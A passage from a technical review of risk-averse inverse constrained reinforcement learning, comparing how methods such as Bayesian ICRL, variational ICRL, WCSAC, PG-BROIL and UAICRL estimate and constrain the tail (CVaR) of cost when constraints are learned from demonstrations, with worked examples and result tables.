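Most of the reduction remains without the epistemic part, because of the run tail and a speed limit that rises as the car learns. The epistemic part prevents roughly four in ten of the remaining car crashes. For the cheetah, the difference between 23 and 11 is within the variation between training runs. The epistemic part also includes a training term that widens the predictions for unfamiliar actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. On a real one-tenth-scale car, RACER failed twice during training and SAC four times, which is too few failures to support a firm conclusion.

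These results are about returns and crashes. A rollover ends the episode with zero reward, which corrects a model that failed to predict it. An ICRL agent that breaks the true constraint gets no such signal. If all its models wrongly assign an action zero constraint cost, nothing that happens afterwards will make their estimates differ.

### Single states and whole runs

The estimate also depends on whether the learner computes CVaR for each state or for the whole run. As the twenty-leg journey in the previous section showed, adding up separate CVaRs can overstate the cost of a run. This can happen with only two states, if exactly one is forbidden, each is equally likely to be the forbidden one, and visiting it costs 1. At α = 0.5, each state's CVaR is 1, so the two add up to 2, but a run through both states always costs 1.

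A learner can also misestimate the CVaR by storing a separate probability for each state and drawing each state's status independently when it simulates a run. In the two-state example, the simulated total is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half of the time and 2 a quarter of the time, which gives a CVaR of 1.5 at α = 0.5. This is too high if exactly one state is forbidden, and too low if the states are either both forbidden or both allowed, because the true total is then 0 or 2 with equal probability and the CVaR is 2.

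The shortfall grows with the length of the run. If a run crosses 100 patches of grass and the only doubt is whether the rule forbids driving on grass, with even odds, the total cost is either 0 or 100, so the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 100. Drawing each patch's cost independently gives totals close to 50, with a standard deviation of 5 and a CVaR of about 57, because most of the uncertainty averages out over 100 separate draws, even though it all concerns one rule.

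To compute the correct tail, the learner has to sample a complete constraint, keep it fixed for the whole run, and add up the cost before selecting the worst cases. Whether it can do this depends on how it represents its uncertainty about the constraint.

### Sampling complete constraints

*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) presents Bayesian ICRL, a method that infers a posterior over constraints instead of a single best one. Each candidate is a set of forbidden states and a penalty for entering them. A world with 81 states has $2^{81}$ possible sets, far too many to list, so the method samples candidates with a Markov chain, a random walk that visits each candidate in proportion to its posterior probability.

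*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) details such a walk for a related method. The method describes states by features, such as being inside a certain zone, and each feature may or may not be a constraint.

1. Start from a random candidate, with a yes-or-no flag and a penalty for each feature.
2. Pick a feature at random, and either flip its flag or shift its penalty by a small random amount.
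3. Compute how likely the data are under the changed candidate.
4. Keep the change if the likelihood has not fallen. If it has, keep the change with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one.
5. Return to step 2, and repeat many times.

Step 4 compares likelihoods only, which amounts to a flat prior: before seeing any data, the learner considers no candidate more probable than another.

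Step 3 takes the most computation when the data are plain demonstrations. The maximum-entropy likelihood depends on what the expert would have done under the candidate, so each new candidate requires solving a new planning problem. Papadimitriou and Brown avoid this by having a person sort the demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and judging each candidate by how well it reproduces the ranking. But their algorithm returns only the most probable candidate, which discards the spread needed for a tail estimate.

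The candidate tail is simple to compute from the samples, because they can be treated as equally likely candidates. Each sample is a complete constraint, so the samples preserve which states the posterior forbids together. Averaging them into a map with one probability per state would lose this information. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Bayesian ICRL computes two summaries, an average of this kind and the single most probable candidate. But Papadimitriou and colleagues name robust policy optimisation as a use for the full posterior.

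With few demonstrations, many candidates explain the data about equally well, so the walk ranges widely and the tail is high, as it should be. How high depends heavily on the prior. The survey describes the starting prior in Bayesian ICRL as uninformative. If this means that all sets of forbidden states are equally likely, any state about which the demonstrations provide no evidence has a 50% chance of being forbidden. For a route through ten such states, with a cost of 1 for each forbidden state, the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 7.2. With the same demonstrations but a prior that forbids each state independently with a probability of 5%, the CVaR is 1.5.

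More demonstrations of the same task may never resolve this uncertainty, because the expert has no reason to go near some of these states. A designer who adjusts the tail level without examining the prior may be tuning the less important setting.

According to the survey, another limitation is that sampling sets of forbidden states is computationally intractable when the states are continuous, so researchers have validated Bayesian ICRL mainly in discrete worlds.

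### A distribution for each action

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea to continuous states in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, variational ICRL, trains a neural network to output a Beta distribution for each state-action pair. This is a distribution over a number $\phi$ between 0 and 1, where $\phi$ measures the degree to which the action is permitted and $1-\phi$ is the cost.

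A Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has mean $a/(a+b)$. For a given mean, a larger sum $a+b$ concentrates the distribution more tightly around that mean, and the tail depends strongly on this sum. When $a$ and $b$ are equal, the mean cost is 0.5, but the CVaR at α = 0.2 is about 0.65 if both are 10, 0.9 if both are 1, and almost 1 if both are 0.1, when nearly all the probability lies close to 0 or 1.

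The network maximises how well the sampled values of $\phi$ explain the demonstrations, minus a penalty for moving away from a Beta prior:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\phi)\big] \;-\; \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\phi\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(\phi)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the data, $q$ is the network's distribution, $p(\phi)$ is the prior, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The exact penalty would compare the whole posterior with the whole prior. The sum over pairs in the data is an approximation that makes training on small batches easy, and it has two consequences for the tail.

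The penalty doesn't apply to pairs outside the data, so nothing keeps the network close to the prior there. The network extrapolates the spread of the cost just as it extrapolates the mean. The distribution may be wide where the expert never went, but the objective doesn't require it to be.

The other concerns repeated visits to the same pair. In exact Bayesian inference, the prior counts once, so its influence fades as data accumulates. Here, if each visit counts separately, it adds a penalty term as well as evidence, so ten times as many visits to the same pairs might not narrow the distribution. Both the width of the tail and its response to more data depend on the prior the designer picked.

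*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* fits a Beta distribution to a whole run, interpreted as the share of people who would judge that run safe, so separate state estimates don't have to be combined afterwards. According to the survey, its network is built to output larger parameters as the number of demonstrations grows, which narrows the distribution. The method then takes a quantile of this distribution, which is similar to using VaR rather than CVaR.

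In the benchmark, Liu and colleagues compared variational ICRL with a method that uses the same maximum-entropy model but learns a single cost function. In five of the seven tasks, simulated robots must stay out of part of their track. The other two are highway driving tasks, one with a speed limit of 40 metres per second and one with a minimum distance of 20 metres between cars. The reward columns include only reward earned without breaking the constraint.

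| Task | Violation rate, single estimate | Violation rate, variational | Reward, single estimate | Reward, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 40% | 0% | 3,020 | 3,810 |
| Ant | 0% | 2% | 8,550 | 13,700 |
| Pendulum | 73% | 39% | 1.02 | 6.64 |
| Walker | 19% | 7% | 127 | 93.4 |
| Swimmer | 88% | 59% | 63.7 | 191 |
| Highway, speed | 31% | 24% | 0.97 | −0.90 |
| Highway, distance | 41% | 31% | 2.15 | 4.60 |

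Policies learned with the variational method broke the true constraint less often in six of the seven tasks, and the difference was statistically significant in five. They still broke the constraint in more than half of the swimmer runs. On 7-by-7 grids, where the learned constraint can be checked cell by cell, this method and the others mostly forbade more cells than the true constraint did, even though their policies matched the expert's well.

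Liu and colleagues attribute the lower violation rates to the agent having to satisfy every sampled constraint. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes the same method as using the distribution only to compute an average. The constraint that Liu and colleagues write down does cap an average, taken over both runs and sampled constraints. The two descriptions would agree if the budget were exactly zero, because capping the mean at zero is as strict as capping the maximum at zero. But a sampled Beta cost is almost never exactly zero, so in practice the agent needs some tolerance, which lets low samples offset high ones.

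The table is therefore evidence for learning a distribution, but not for using its tail. It also does not show what happens when demonstrations are scarce. The benchmark's research questions cover faulty demonstrations, noisy environments, several constraints at once and exact recovery of the constraint, but not the number of demonstrations.

### Ensembles and dropout

Ensembles and dropout are easier to add to an existing neural network, but the designer doesn't write down a prior for either. The networks' architecture, random starting weights and training settings take the place of a prior.

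The members of an ensemble need to make similar predictions on the data and different ones elsewhere. Stachowicz and Levine expect this because training pushes the predictions together only on the data. With fewer demonstrations, training leaves the predictions unconstrained in more places, so their spread can grow, but how much depends on how differently the networks happen to extrapolate. Members that share an architecture may all predict a low cost in the same unexplored region, in which case the tail is as low as the mean.

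The size of the ensemble also limits the tail. If five equally weighted members each predict an expected cost for the policy, the candidate tail contains only the highest prediction at α = 0.2 and at every smaller α.

In addition to disagreement between models, RACER uses an extra training term that widens each model's own distribution for actions beyond the current speed limit. That distribution would normally represent chance, but now it also includes epistemic uncertainty. The pooled tail captures this added spread, whereas the candidate tail would average it away within each model, so the method isn't suited to all three tails.

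Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units. It is commonly used during training to prevent overfitting, and leaving it on afterwards makes a single network produce a range of outputs, one for each selection. According to the survey, Xu and Liu use dropout to approximate a distribution over the parameters of their constraint model, alongside artificial runs that fill gaps in the data. Training can make the network's outputs consistent where it has data. But the designer fixes the share of units to switch off in advance, regardless of the number of demonstrations, so the spread in unfamiliar states reflects that setting as well as the lack of data.

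Both methods can produce complete constraints if the learner uses them consistently. Each RACER model learns to estimate future returns from its own later predictions, so if it predicts low returns late in a run, its estimate at the start falls too. With dropout, the learner has to keep the same units switched off for a whole run. Choosing new units at every step would repeat the mistake with the 100 patches of grass and make a long run look safer than it is.

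## How is a policy trained against a tail estimate of cost?

A learner that can sample complete constraints can replace the expected cost in the CMDP with a tail estimate. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X_\pi) \le \epsilon ,$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the policy's expected discounted reward and $\epsilon$ is the budget. For the candidate tail, $X_\pi$ is the policy's expected cost under a constraint drawn from the posterior. For the run tail and the pooled tail, it is the cost of a single run.

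A common approach turns the constraint into a price. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that one unit of cost cancels. With the minimum formula for CVaR, the problem is

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{\pi,\,\eta}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\Big(\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X_\pi-\eta)_+\big] - \epsilon\Big).$$

The learner can improve the policy and the threshold $\eta$ together, because it adjusts both to increase this expression. In *TRC*, Kim and Oh (2022) describe two earlier methods, by Chow and colleagues and by Ying and colleagues, that combine the formula with a multiplier in this way.

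### One round of training

For a constraint learned from demonstrations, a round could go as follows:

1. Run the current policy several times and draw candidate constraints from the posterior.
2. Add up the cost of each run under each candidate, then average over the runs to get one expected cost per candidate.
3. Set $\eta$ to the VaR of these expected costs.
4. Average the excess above $\eta$ across the candidates, divide it by α and add $\eta$. The result is the estimated CVaR.
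5. Update the policy to increase its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost under the candidates in the tail.
6. Raise $\lambda$ if the CVaR is above the budget and lower it if the CVaR is below, stopping at zero.

For the pooled tail, the learner skips the averaging in step 2 and keeps every pair of a run and a candidate. With or without the averaging, it can reuse the same runs for all the candidates, so adding candidates takes more computation but doesn't require more runs.

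In step 5, the learner gives the candidate cost functions the same weights as the adversary does in the dual form. It then averages them into a single cost function, so the policy update is an ordinary reinforcement learning step with a penalised reward. The learner must recompute the weights every round, because changing the policy to reduce its cost under one candidate may move another candidate into the tail.

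Suppose the learner can choose only between routes A and B from the earlier example, with rewards of 6 and 8, a budget of 1 and α = 0.2. It currently takes route B, and $\lambda$ is 1. Route B has a CVaR of 1.5, so with a step size of 0.2 the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; 1 + 0.2\,(1.5 - 1)\} = 1.1 .$$

Route B is now worth 8 − 1.1 × 1.5 = 6.35, which is still more than route A's 6. After three more updates $\lambda$ reaches 1.4, route B is worth only 5.9, and the learner switches to A. Route A has zero cost, so the next update lowers $\lambda$ to 1.2, and B is again worth more than A. From then on the learner repeats two rounds on B and one on A.

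The best policy that combines the two routes takes B in two-thirds of runs. Its CVaR is exactly 1 and its expected reward is 7.33. It meets the budget only because the candidate tail averages over chance. Its pooled tail is 1.33, so a designer who uses that tail would reject it.

Neural policies change more gradually, but Kim and Oh warn that an oscillating multiplier can still make training unstable. Their method limits how far each update can change the policy and uses no multiplier. They derive an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR from data gathered with the old one, and maximise reward while keeping that bound within the cost limit. If no nearby policy meets the limit, the update ignores reward and only reduces the CVaR. They drop one term of the bound to avoid very small steps, so the constraint holds only approximately.

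### Predicting the tail with a critic

Estimating the tail of the cost from complete runs takes many samples when runs are long. A critic, which is a network that predicts the remaining cost from the current state and action, lets the learner update the policy from single steps instead, including steps from earlier runs.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, built such a critic for costs that the agent observes. They give the example of a two-step task where each move earns 1 and costs 1, and the budget is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an expected cost of 1.8, yet 81% of its runs cost 2. Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, therefore constrains the run tail. It treats the remaining cost as normally distributed, with a mean $Q$ and a variance $V$ that two networks learn, and computes

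$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = Q(s,a) + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V(s,a)} ,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor in front of the standard deviation is 0 at α = 1, 0.80 at α = 0.5, 1.75 at α = 0.1 and 2.67 at α = 0.01. The policy maximises predicted reward, plus a bonus for varied actions, minus the multiplier times this estimate.

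For a fixed cost function, their rule for learning the variance simplifies to

$$V(s,a) = \gamma^2\big(\mathbb{E}[V(s',a')] + \mathrm{Var}[Q(s',a')]\big),$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. Only chance in the next state and action adds variance, so the estimate leaves out uncertainty about the constraint. To include it, the learner would have to use the mean and standard deviation of the expected cost across candidates.

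As route C showed earlier, the normal distribution is a poor fit for that purpose. Take a route that costs 1 if the constraint forbids it and 0 otherwise, with α = 0.2:

| Probability that the route is forbidden | True CVaR | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The formula can be too low or too high, and in the last row it exceeds the largest possible cost. It underestimates CVaR most when a high cost has a probability close to α. For a given mean and standard deviation, the true CVaR can be as high as the mean plus $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$ standard deviations. This factor is 2 at α = 0.2, compared with 1.40 in the formula, and 9.95 at α = 0.01, compared with 2.67. The possible underestimate therefore grows as the designer lowers α to be more cautious.

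The Gaussian critic comes from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), which defends it as fast enough to compute at every update. The paper also argues that assuming light tails is not very restrictive when a collision limits the loss. The costs in the table are also limited, but the formula is still wrong for them.

A quantile critic makes no assumption about the shape of the cost distribution. It takes a fraction between 0 and 1 as an extra input and predicts the cost that this fraction of outcomes will fall below. For a fraction of 0.9, training penalises a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the penalty is smallest when 90% of outcomes fall below the prediction. The critic learns from single steps by comparing its prediction with the current cost plus its own discounted prediction for the next step. Averaging its predictions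 at random fractions between 1 − α and 1 estimates the CVaR.

*Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) compared the Gaussian and quantile critics in a simulated game about spies. Bolder missions gather more information but leave more traces, which count as cost. When every spy carried out 100 missions, total costs were close to normally distributed, and policies trained with either critic kept the tail within the budget. In a second version, spies who had gathered too little information after five missions had to retire, which gave the cost distribution two separate peaks. The policy trained with the Gaussian critic then stayed within the budget only when α was 0.7 or more, while the one trained with the quantile critic did so at every α tested.

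The quantile critic also did better in two harder robot navigation tasks, but the shape of the tail can't fully explain the difference. At α = 1 the Gaussian formula reduces to the mean, so both critics estimate the same quantity. Even then, in one task with a budget of 25, the policy trained with the Gaussian critic had an average cost of 40, compared with 23 for the quantile critic.

Yang and colleagues also have to discount the budget, because the critics predict discounted cost. With $\gamma$ = 0.99 and runs of up to 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 becomes about 2.5. This conversion assumes that costs build up evenly over a run, which they acknowledge is not strictly true.

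*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that if the critic underestimates the tail cost early in training, the multiplier stays too low and the policy keeps violating the constraint. The paper proposes basing the penalty on the agent's actual performance. For a learned constraint, this would correct the critic's errors but not the posterior's, because the learner still has to compute the cost of the agent's runs from its candidate constraints.

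*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a separate data-gathering policy to Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic to counter over-cautious exploration. If an optimistic lower bound on the CVaR is within the budget, this policy shifts its actions towards higher reward; otherwise, it shifts them towards lower cost. The critic can learn from this exploration what an action leads to, but not whether the expert's constraint forbids it.

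### Training under uncertain rewards

The closest worked-out methods for uncertainty from demonstrations concern rewards. Brown and colleagues call theirs BROIL, after the title of their paper. It starts from a posterior over reward functions, which it samples with a Markov chain, as Bayesian ICRL does for constraints. BROIL then looks for the policy that maximises

$$w\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-w)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)] ,$$

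where $R$ is a reward function from the posterior and $\psi$ is the policy's expected return, or that return minus the demonstrator's. Low returns are bad, so CVaR here averages the lowest share α. A weight $w$ of 1 gives the policy that is best on average, and 0 gives the one with the best tail.

The linear program describes a policy by its visits. Let $u(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected return under a sampled reward $r_i$ is then the sum $r_i^\top u$, which is linear in $u$. With $p_i$ for the probability of each sample, the program is

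$$\max_{u,\,\sigma}\; w\sum_i p_i\, r_i^\top u + (1-w)\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i p_i\,(\sigma - r_i^\top u)_+\Big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a (I-\gamma P_a^\top)\,u^a = p_0, \qquad u \ge 0 .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the counterpart of $\eta$ for returns, $P_a$ contains the transition probabilities for action $a$, and $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The equality requires the visits to each state to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. Dividing each $u(s,a)$ by the total for its state gives the policy, which may be randomised. This computation took about two minutes on a 60-by-60 grid. An earlier method, which applies CVaR to random outcomes under a known reward, took two hours on a similar grid.

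One experiment uses a prior over the costs of running a factory, with no demonstrations. In each of four stages of wear, the owner can replace a machine's parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheaper on average, but its possible cost has a longer tail as the machine ages. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and α = 0.01, the policy that was best on average never replaced parts. The policy with the best tail always replaced them in the oldest stage and sometimes in the two stages before it. Intermediate weightings of the average and the tail gave up a little expected return for a much better tail. The tail at this α contains 20 samples, so its estimate depends on a few extreme draws.

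In the grid of red and white cells described earlier, BROIL also had a better mean and tail than two established methods. One of them, a worst-case method, avoided red cells but put so much weight on matching the demonstrator's pattern of visits that it often took a long time to finish.

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended the method to continuous states and unknown dynamics. Each round of their algorithm, PG-BROIL, runs the policy, estimates its return $v_i$ under every sampled reward, and finds $\sigma$ by trying each $v_i$ in turn, which is enough because the function to maximise is made of straight segments that meet at those values. The policy gradient then weights reward function $i$ by

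$$p_i\Big(w + \frac{1-w}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{1}[v_i \le \sigma]\Big).$$

At $w$ = 0.8 and α = 0.05, for example, a reward function in the tail counts six times as much as an equally probable one outside it. (The formula gives full weight to the sample at the edge of the tail, which should count only in part. This matters when there are few samples.)

Javed and colleagues first tested PG-BROIL with known priors. In one task, a robot could take a shortcut through grey terrain that was worth 5 on average but carried a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. As $w$ fell, the robot went from crossing the terrain directly to avoiding it almost entirely. At $w$ = 0, however, the policy had a lower mean and a worse tail than at $w$ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training when the objective depends only on the tail.

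They then inferred rewards from a few ranked demonstrations. The most informative comparison is with Bayesian REX, which infers the posterior over rewards in the same way but optimises the policy for the average reward function.

| Task and measure (per run) | Bayesian REX | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: pieces of trash collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| TrashBot: steps in the grey border | 1.2 | 0.1 |
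| Robot arm: steps in the uncertain region | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Robot arm: steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |

In TrashBot, three ranked pairs of demonstrations were supposed to teach a robot to collect trash and stay out of a grey border. Under the posterior average, being in the white area earned about as much reward as picking up trash, so the robot had little reason to collect any. Many individual reward functions penalised the white area, and hedging against them led the robot to collect more trash. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, and none of the five other methods scored above 1.7.

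These comparisons somewhat favour PG-BROIL because Javed and colleagues report the best weight for both TrashBot and Boxing. The robot-arm result comes from only three training runs and varied widely between tests. The sampled rewards in the arm's uncertain region ranged from −1 to +1, so avoiding it was cautious, but no demonstration entered the region, so we can't tell from them whether avoiding it was right.

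The TrashBot results are also some evidence about which tail to use. RAIL, a method that applies CVaR to random runs under a single learned reward, collected 1.1 pieces and spent 2.2 steps in the grey border. Javed and colleagues attribute this poor result to its neglect of uncertainty about the reward. But RAIL differs from PG-BROIL in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of tail.

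### From an uncertain reward to an uncertain cost

In ICRL the reward $r$ is usually known, and the samples are cost functions $c_i$. The same steps give another linear program, in which the tail moves from the objective into a constraint:

$$\max_{u,\,\eta,\,z}\; r^\top u \quad \text{subject to} \quad \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i \le \epsilon, \quad z_i \ge c_i^\top u - \eta, \quad z_i \ge 0 ,$$

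with the same conditions on $u$ as before. The variable $z_i$ is the excess cost under candidate $i$. The program covers the candidate tail only, because the tail over individual runs is not a function of $\sum_i p_i z_i$, which contains nothing but expected costs.

In this version, there may be no policy that meets the budget. The expert's behaviour usually meets it in the training task, since the posterior rules out candidates that forbid that behaviour. But if the agent starts somewhere new, like the top right corner of Brown and colleagues' grid, every route from there may have a high cost under some candidate. The designer then needs a fallback, such as Kim and Oh's rule of reducing the tail estimate and ignoring reward.

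The candidate costs also need a common scale, for instance a cost of 1 for each forbidden step. Brown and colleagues give every sampled reward the same overall size because scaling a reward doesn't change which policy is best. But the scale of a cost affects which policies fit a given budget. If two candidates forbid the same cell, one at a cost of 1 and the other at 100, the second will dominate the tail, even though both fit demonstrations of a hard constraint equally well.

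The improvement in TrashBot is also unlikely to carry over. Hedging helped there because the average reward was misleading. When the reward is known, a smaller α only removes policies from the allowed set, so the best achievable reward cannot rise.

### A budget or a weight?

A designer could also keep $\lambda$ fixed and maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times the CVaR of cost. BROIL similarly uses a fixed weight $w$, which gives the tail $(1-w)/w$ times as much weight as the mean. Such an objective has a solution even when no policy fits the budget, and its weight cannot oscillate because it is fixed.

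The penalty per unit of CVaR is hard to choose because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. At α = 0.2, routes A, B and C have rewards of 6, 8 and 10 and CVaRs of 0, 1.5 and 5. With a penalty of 1 per unit, their rewards minus penalties are 6, 6.5 and 5, so the learner takes B. If a new task doubles every reward, these values become 12, 14.5 and 15, and the learner takes C although the constraint hasn't changed. With a CVaR limit of 1.5 instead of a penalty, it would take B in both tasks. Javed and colleagues used weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.3 in their three tasks with demonstrations, which correspond to penalties of about 0.25, 5.7 and 2.3 per unit of CVaR.

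*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tests Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic with the multiplier fixed at 5. The tail cost at α = 0.1 stayed within a budget of 25 in every training run on two simulated walking tasks, but not on two others. Because the multiplier was fixed, the budget did not influence the policy's training. Errors in the Gaussian critic may also have contributed to the overruns.

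Using a fixed penalty weight on CVaR can also miss solutions that a limit on CVaR would find. If route B earned 7 instead of 8, it would still be the best single route with a CVaR of at most 1.5, but no penalty weight would select it. The learner would prefer C at weights below 0.8 and A at weights above 0.8. A policy that takes C in 30% of runs and A in the rest has the same CVaR as B and a higher expected reward of 7.2.

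## How does the tail level trade violations against reward?

A lower tail level α leaves fewer policies within the budget, so it can reduce reward. How much safety improves in return depends on which policies are excluded. In the earlier example with three routes, ten equally likely candidate constraints and a budget of 1, varying α over its whole range produces only three outcomes.

| Tail level | Best route within the budget | Reward | Chance of exceeding the budget |
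|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 10 | 20% |
| From 0.5 to just under 1 | B | 8 | 10% |
| Under 0.5 | A | 6 | 0% |

Route C has a CVaR of 1/α at any level from 0.2 up, so it fits the budget only when α is 1. Route B has a CVaR of 0.5/α at any level from 0.4 up, and fits until α drops below 0.5. Behaviour therefore changes in jumps. A designer who tried levels of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6 would see no difference and might conclude that the setting does nothing, yet lowering it from 0.5 to 0.49 would reduce the reward by a quarter. The budget also affects where the jumps occur. With a budget of 1.5, route C would fit at any level from two-thirds up, and route B at any level from 0.2 up.

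An agent that can randomise gives up reward more gradually. For example, it could mix routes A and B, as in the previous section's training example, with a limit on the candidate tail.

| Tail level | Share of runs on B | Expected reward | Expected cost under the worst candidate | Chance of exceeding the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 8.00 | 2.00 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 7.60 | 1.60 | 10% |
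| 0.2 | 67% | 7.33 | 1.33 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 7.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

As α decreases, the reward falls steadily, but the chance of exceeding the budget stays at 10% until α reaches 0.1. Until then, the overruns get smaller. Many experiments report only the violation rate, not the size of the overruns, so they can miss part of what a lower α achieves.

### A tail for noise, artificial runs for scarce data

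Xu and Liu's uncertainty-aware ICRL (UAICRL) combines a CVaR constraint with inference from demonstrations. It treats the two kinds of uncertainty separately and uses CVaR only for the uncertainty due to chance.

The policy has to keep the CVaR of its total cost, taken over random runs, within the budget. A critic with 64 quantiles uses the current learned cost function to predict the distribution of the remaining cost from each state. The tail covers variation between runs, so having few demonstrations doesn't in itself raise the estimate.

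For scarce data, UAICRL generates artificial runs:

1. Train a network on the expert's runs to assign a "flow" to each action in each state. Training makes the flow into a state match the flow out of it, and gives a reward of 1 for ending where a recorded run ended.
2. Train a second network in the same way on the current policy's runs.
3. Generate new runs from each network by choosing actions with probabilities proportional to their flow.
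4. Add the first network's runs to the demonstrations and the second network's runs to the policy's data, then update the cost function on both.

In one grid world, Xu and Liu show a generated run that was missing from the small set of demonstrations. A cost function trained with such runs forbade fewer permitted cells than one trained without them. Adding generated runs therefore tends to lower the cost of undemonstrated behaviour, whereas a CVaR over candidate constraints would raise it. This relies on every step of the generated runs being permitted, not just the last. In the cartoon of the two bridges, the lion's bridge also leads to the goal, so a generated run across it would teach the learner that it is safe.

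UAICRL has a further training term that rewards each version of the cost network produced by dropout for being unsure about unfamiliar runs. This discourages the versions from confidently contradicting one another. UAICRL thus tries to reduce the disagreement that a tail over candidate costs would use to raise the cost.

### Results with learned constraints

Xu and Liu first tested UAICRL in three 7-by-7 grid worlds, where a random action replaced the agent's choice in 1% or 0.1% of steps.

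| Grid world | Random actions | Violation rate, variational ICRL | Violation rate, UAICRL | Reward, variational ICRL | Reward, UAICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 35% | 13% | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1% | 33% | 9% | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1% | 45% | 34% | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 19% | 9% | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 28% | 7% | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 53% | 38% | 0.07 | 0.40 |

UAICRL had the lowest violation rate of the five methods in all six cases and the highest reward in five of them. Random actions can't explain most of the violations that remain. A ten-step run has about a 1% chance of containing a random action at the lower noise setting, yet 38% of runs in the third environment broke the constraint. The other violations must come from errors in the learned constraint, which the tail of the distribution over runs doesn't cover, or from the policy itself.

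The next tests used five simulated robots from the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, with random noise added to every movement. The learner had 10 demonstrations for the half-cheetah and 50 for each of the others. Xu and Liu fixed one tail level per task. The table shows results at the highest noise setting, where "single estimate" means the method of Anwar and colleagues. Reward includes only what the agent earned before breaking the constraint.

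| Task | UAICRL's tail level | Violation rate, single estimate | Violation rate, variational | Violation rate, UAICRL | Reward, single estimate | Reward, variational | Reward, UAICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0.25 | 67% | 57% | 7% | 343 | 615 | 1,714 |
| Pendulum | 0.25 | 93% | 91% | 52% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Ant | 0.95 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 965 | 642 | 1,314 |
| Walker | 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 167 | 92 | 400 |
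| Swimmer | 0.95 | 90% | 88% | 86% | 91 | 106 | 177 |

Violations fell sharply only in the two tasks with α = 0.25. The other three used 0.95, which by the paper's definition averages over all but the best 5% of outcomes. Because costs can't be negative, this estimate is at most about 5% above the mean, so UAICRL was almost neutral towards risk in those tasks. The pattern suggests that a lower α reduces violations, but it comes from comparing different tasks rather than varying α within one. The tasks differ in many other ways, and the walker had no violations to prevent.

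UAICRL also earned more reward in every task, so the table shows no trade-off. Part of the gain came from the artificial runs. In the half-cheetah, ant and walker tasks, a version without them earned clearly less reward and committed more violations. The artificial runs made little difference in the pendulum and swimmer tasks, which Xu and Liu attribute to the smaller range of states, since the same number of demonstrations covers more of it. The drop from 93% to 52% in the pendulum task therefore probably came more from how UAICRL handles chance.

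More noise did not always lead to more violations. Xu and Liu explain that when noise is slight, the critic estimates almost no spread in the costs, so the constraint is less sensitive to risk. The tail cost is then close to the mean cost at any tail level.

They also tested the benchmark's highway task, which is based on recorded traffic, with a speed limit and noise added to the controls. UAICRL earned the highest reward and kept violations fairly low. Another method, which adds a penalty to the reward for behaviour unlike the expert's, broke the limit less often but drove too cautiously to earn much. It doesn't use CVaR, so excess caution can occur without tail estimates. When the demonstrations obeyed a minimum distance between cars as well as the speed limit, rewards fell considerably and the violation rate hardly changed.

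### The test that isolates CVaR

In all these comparisons, UAICRL differs from the other methods in several ways at once. Xu and Liu removed most of these differences in one further experiment. They gave the agents the true constraint instead of having them infer it, then trained the same algorithm with a limit on either the mean cost or the CVaR at α = 0.25, using the robot tasks at three noise settings.

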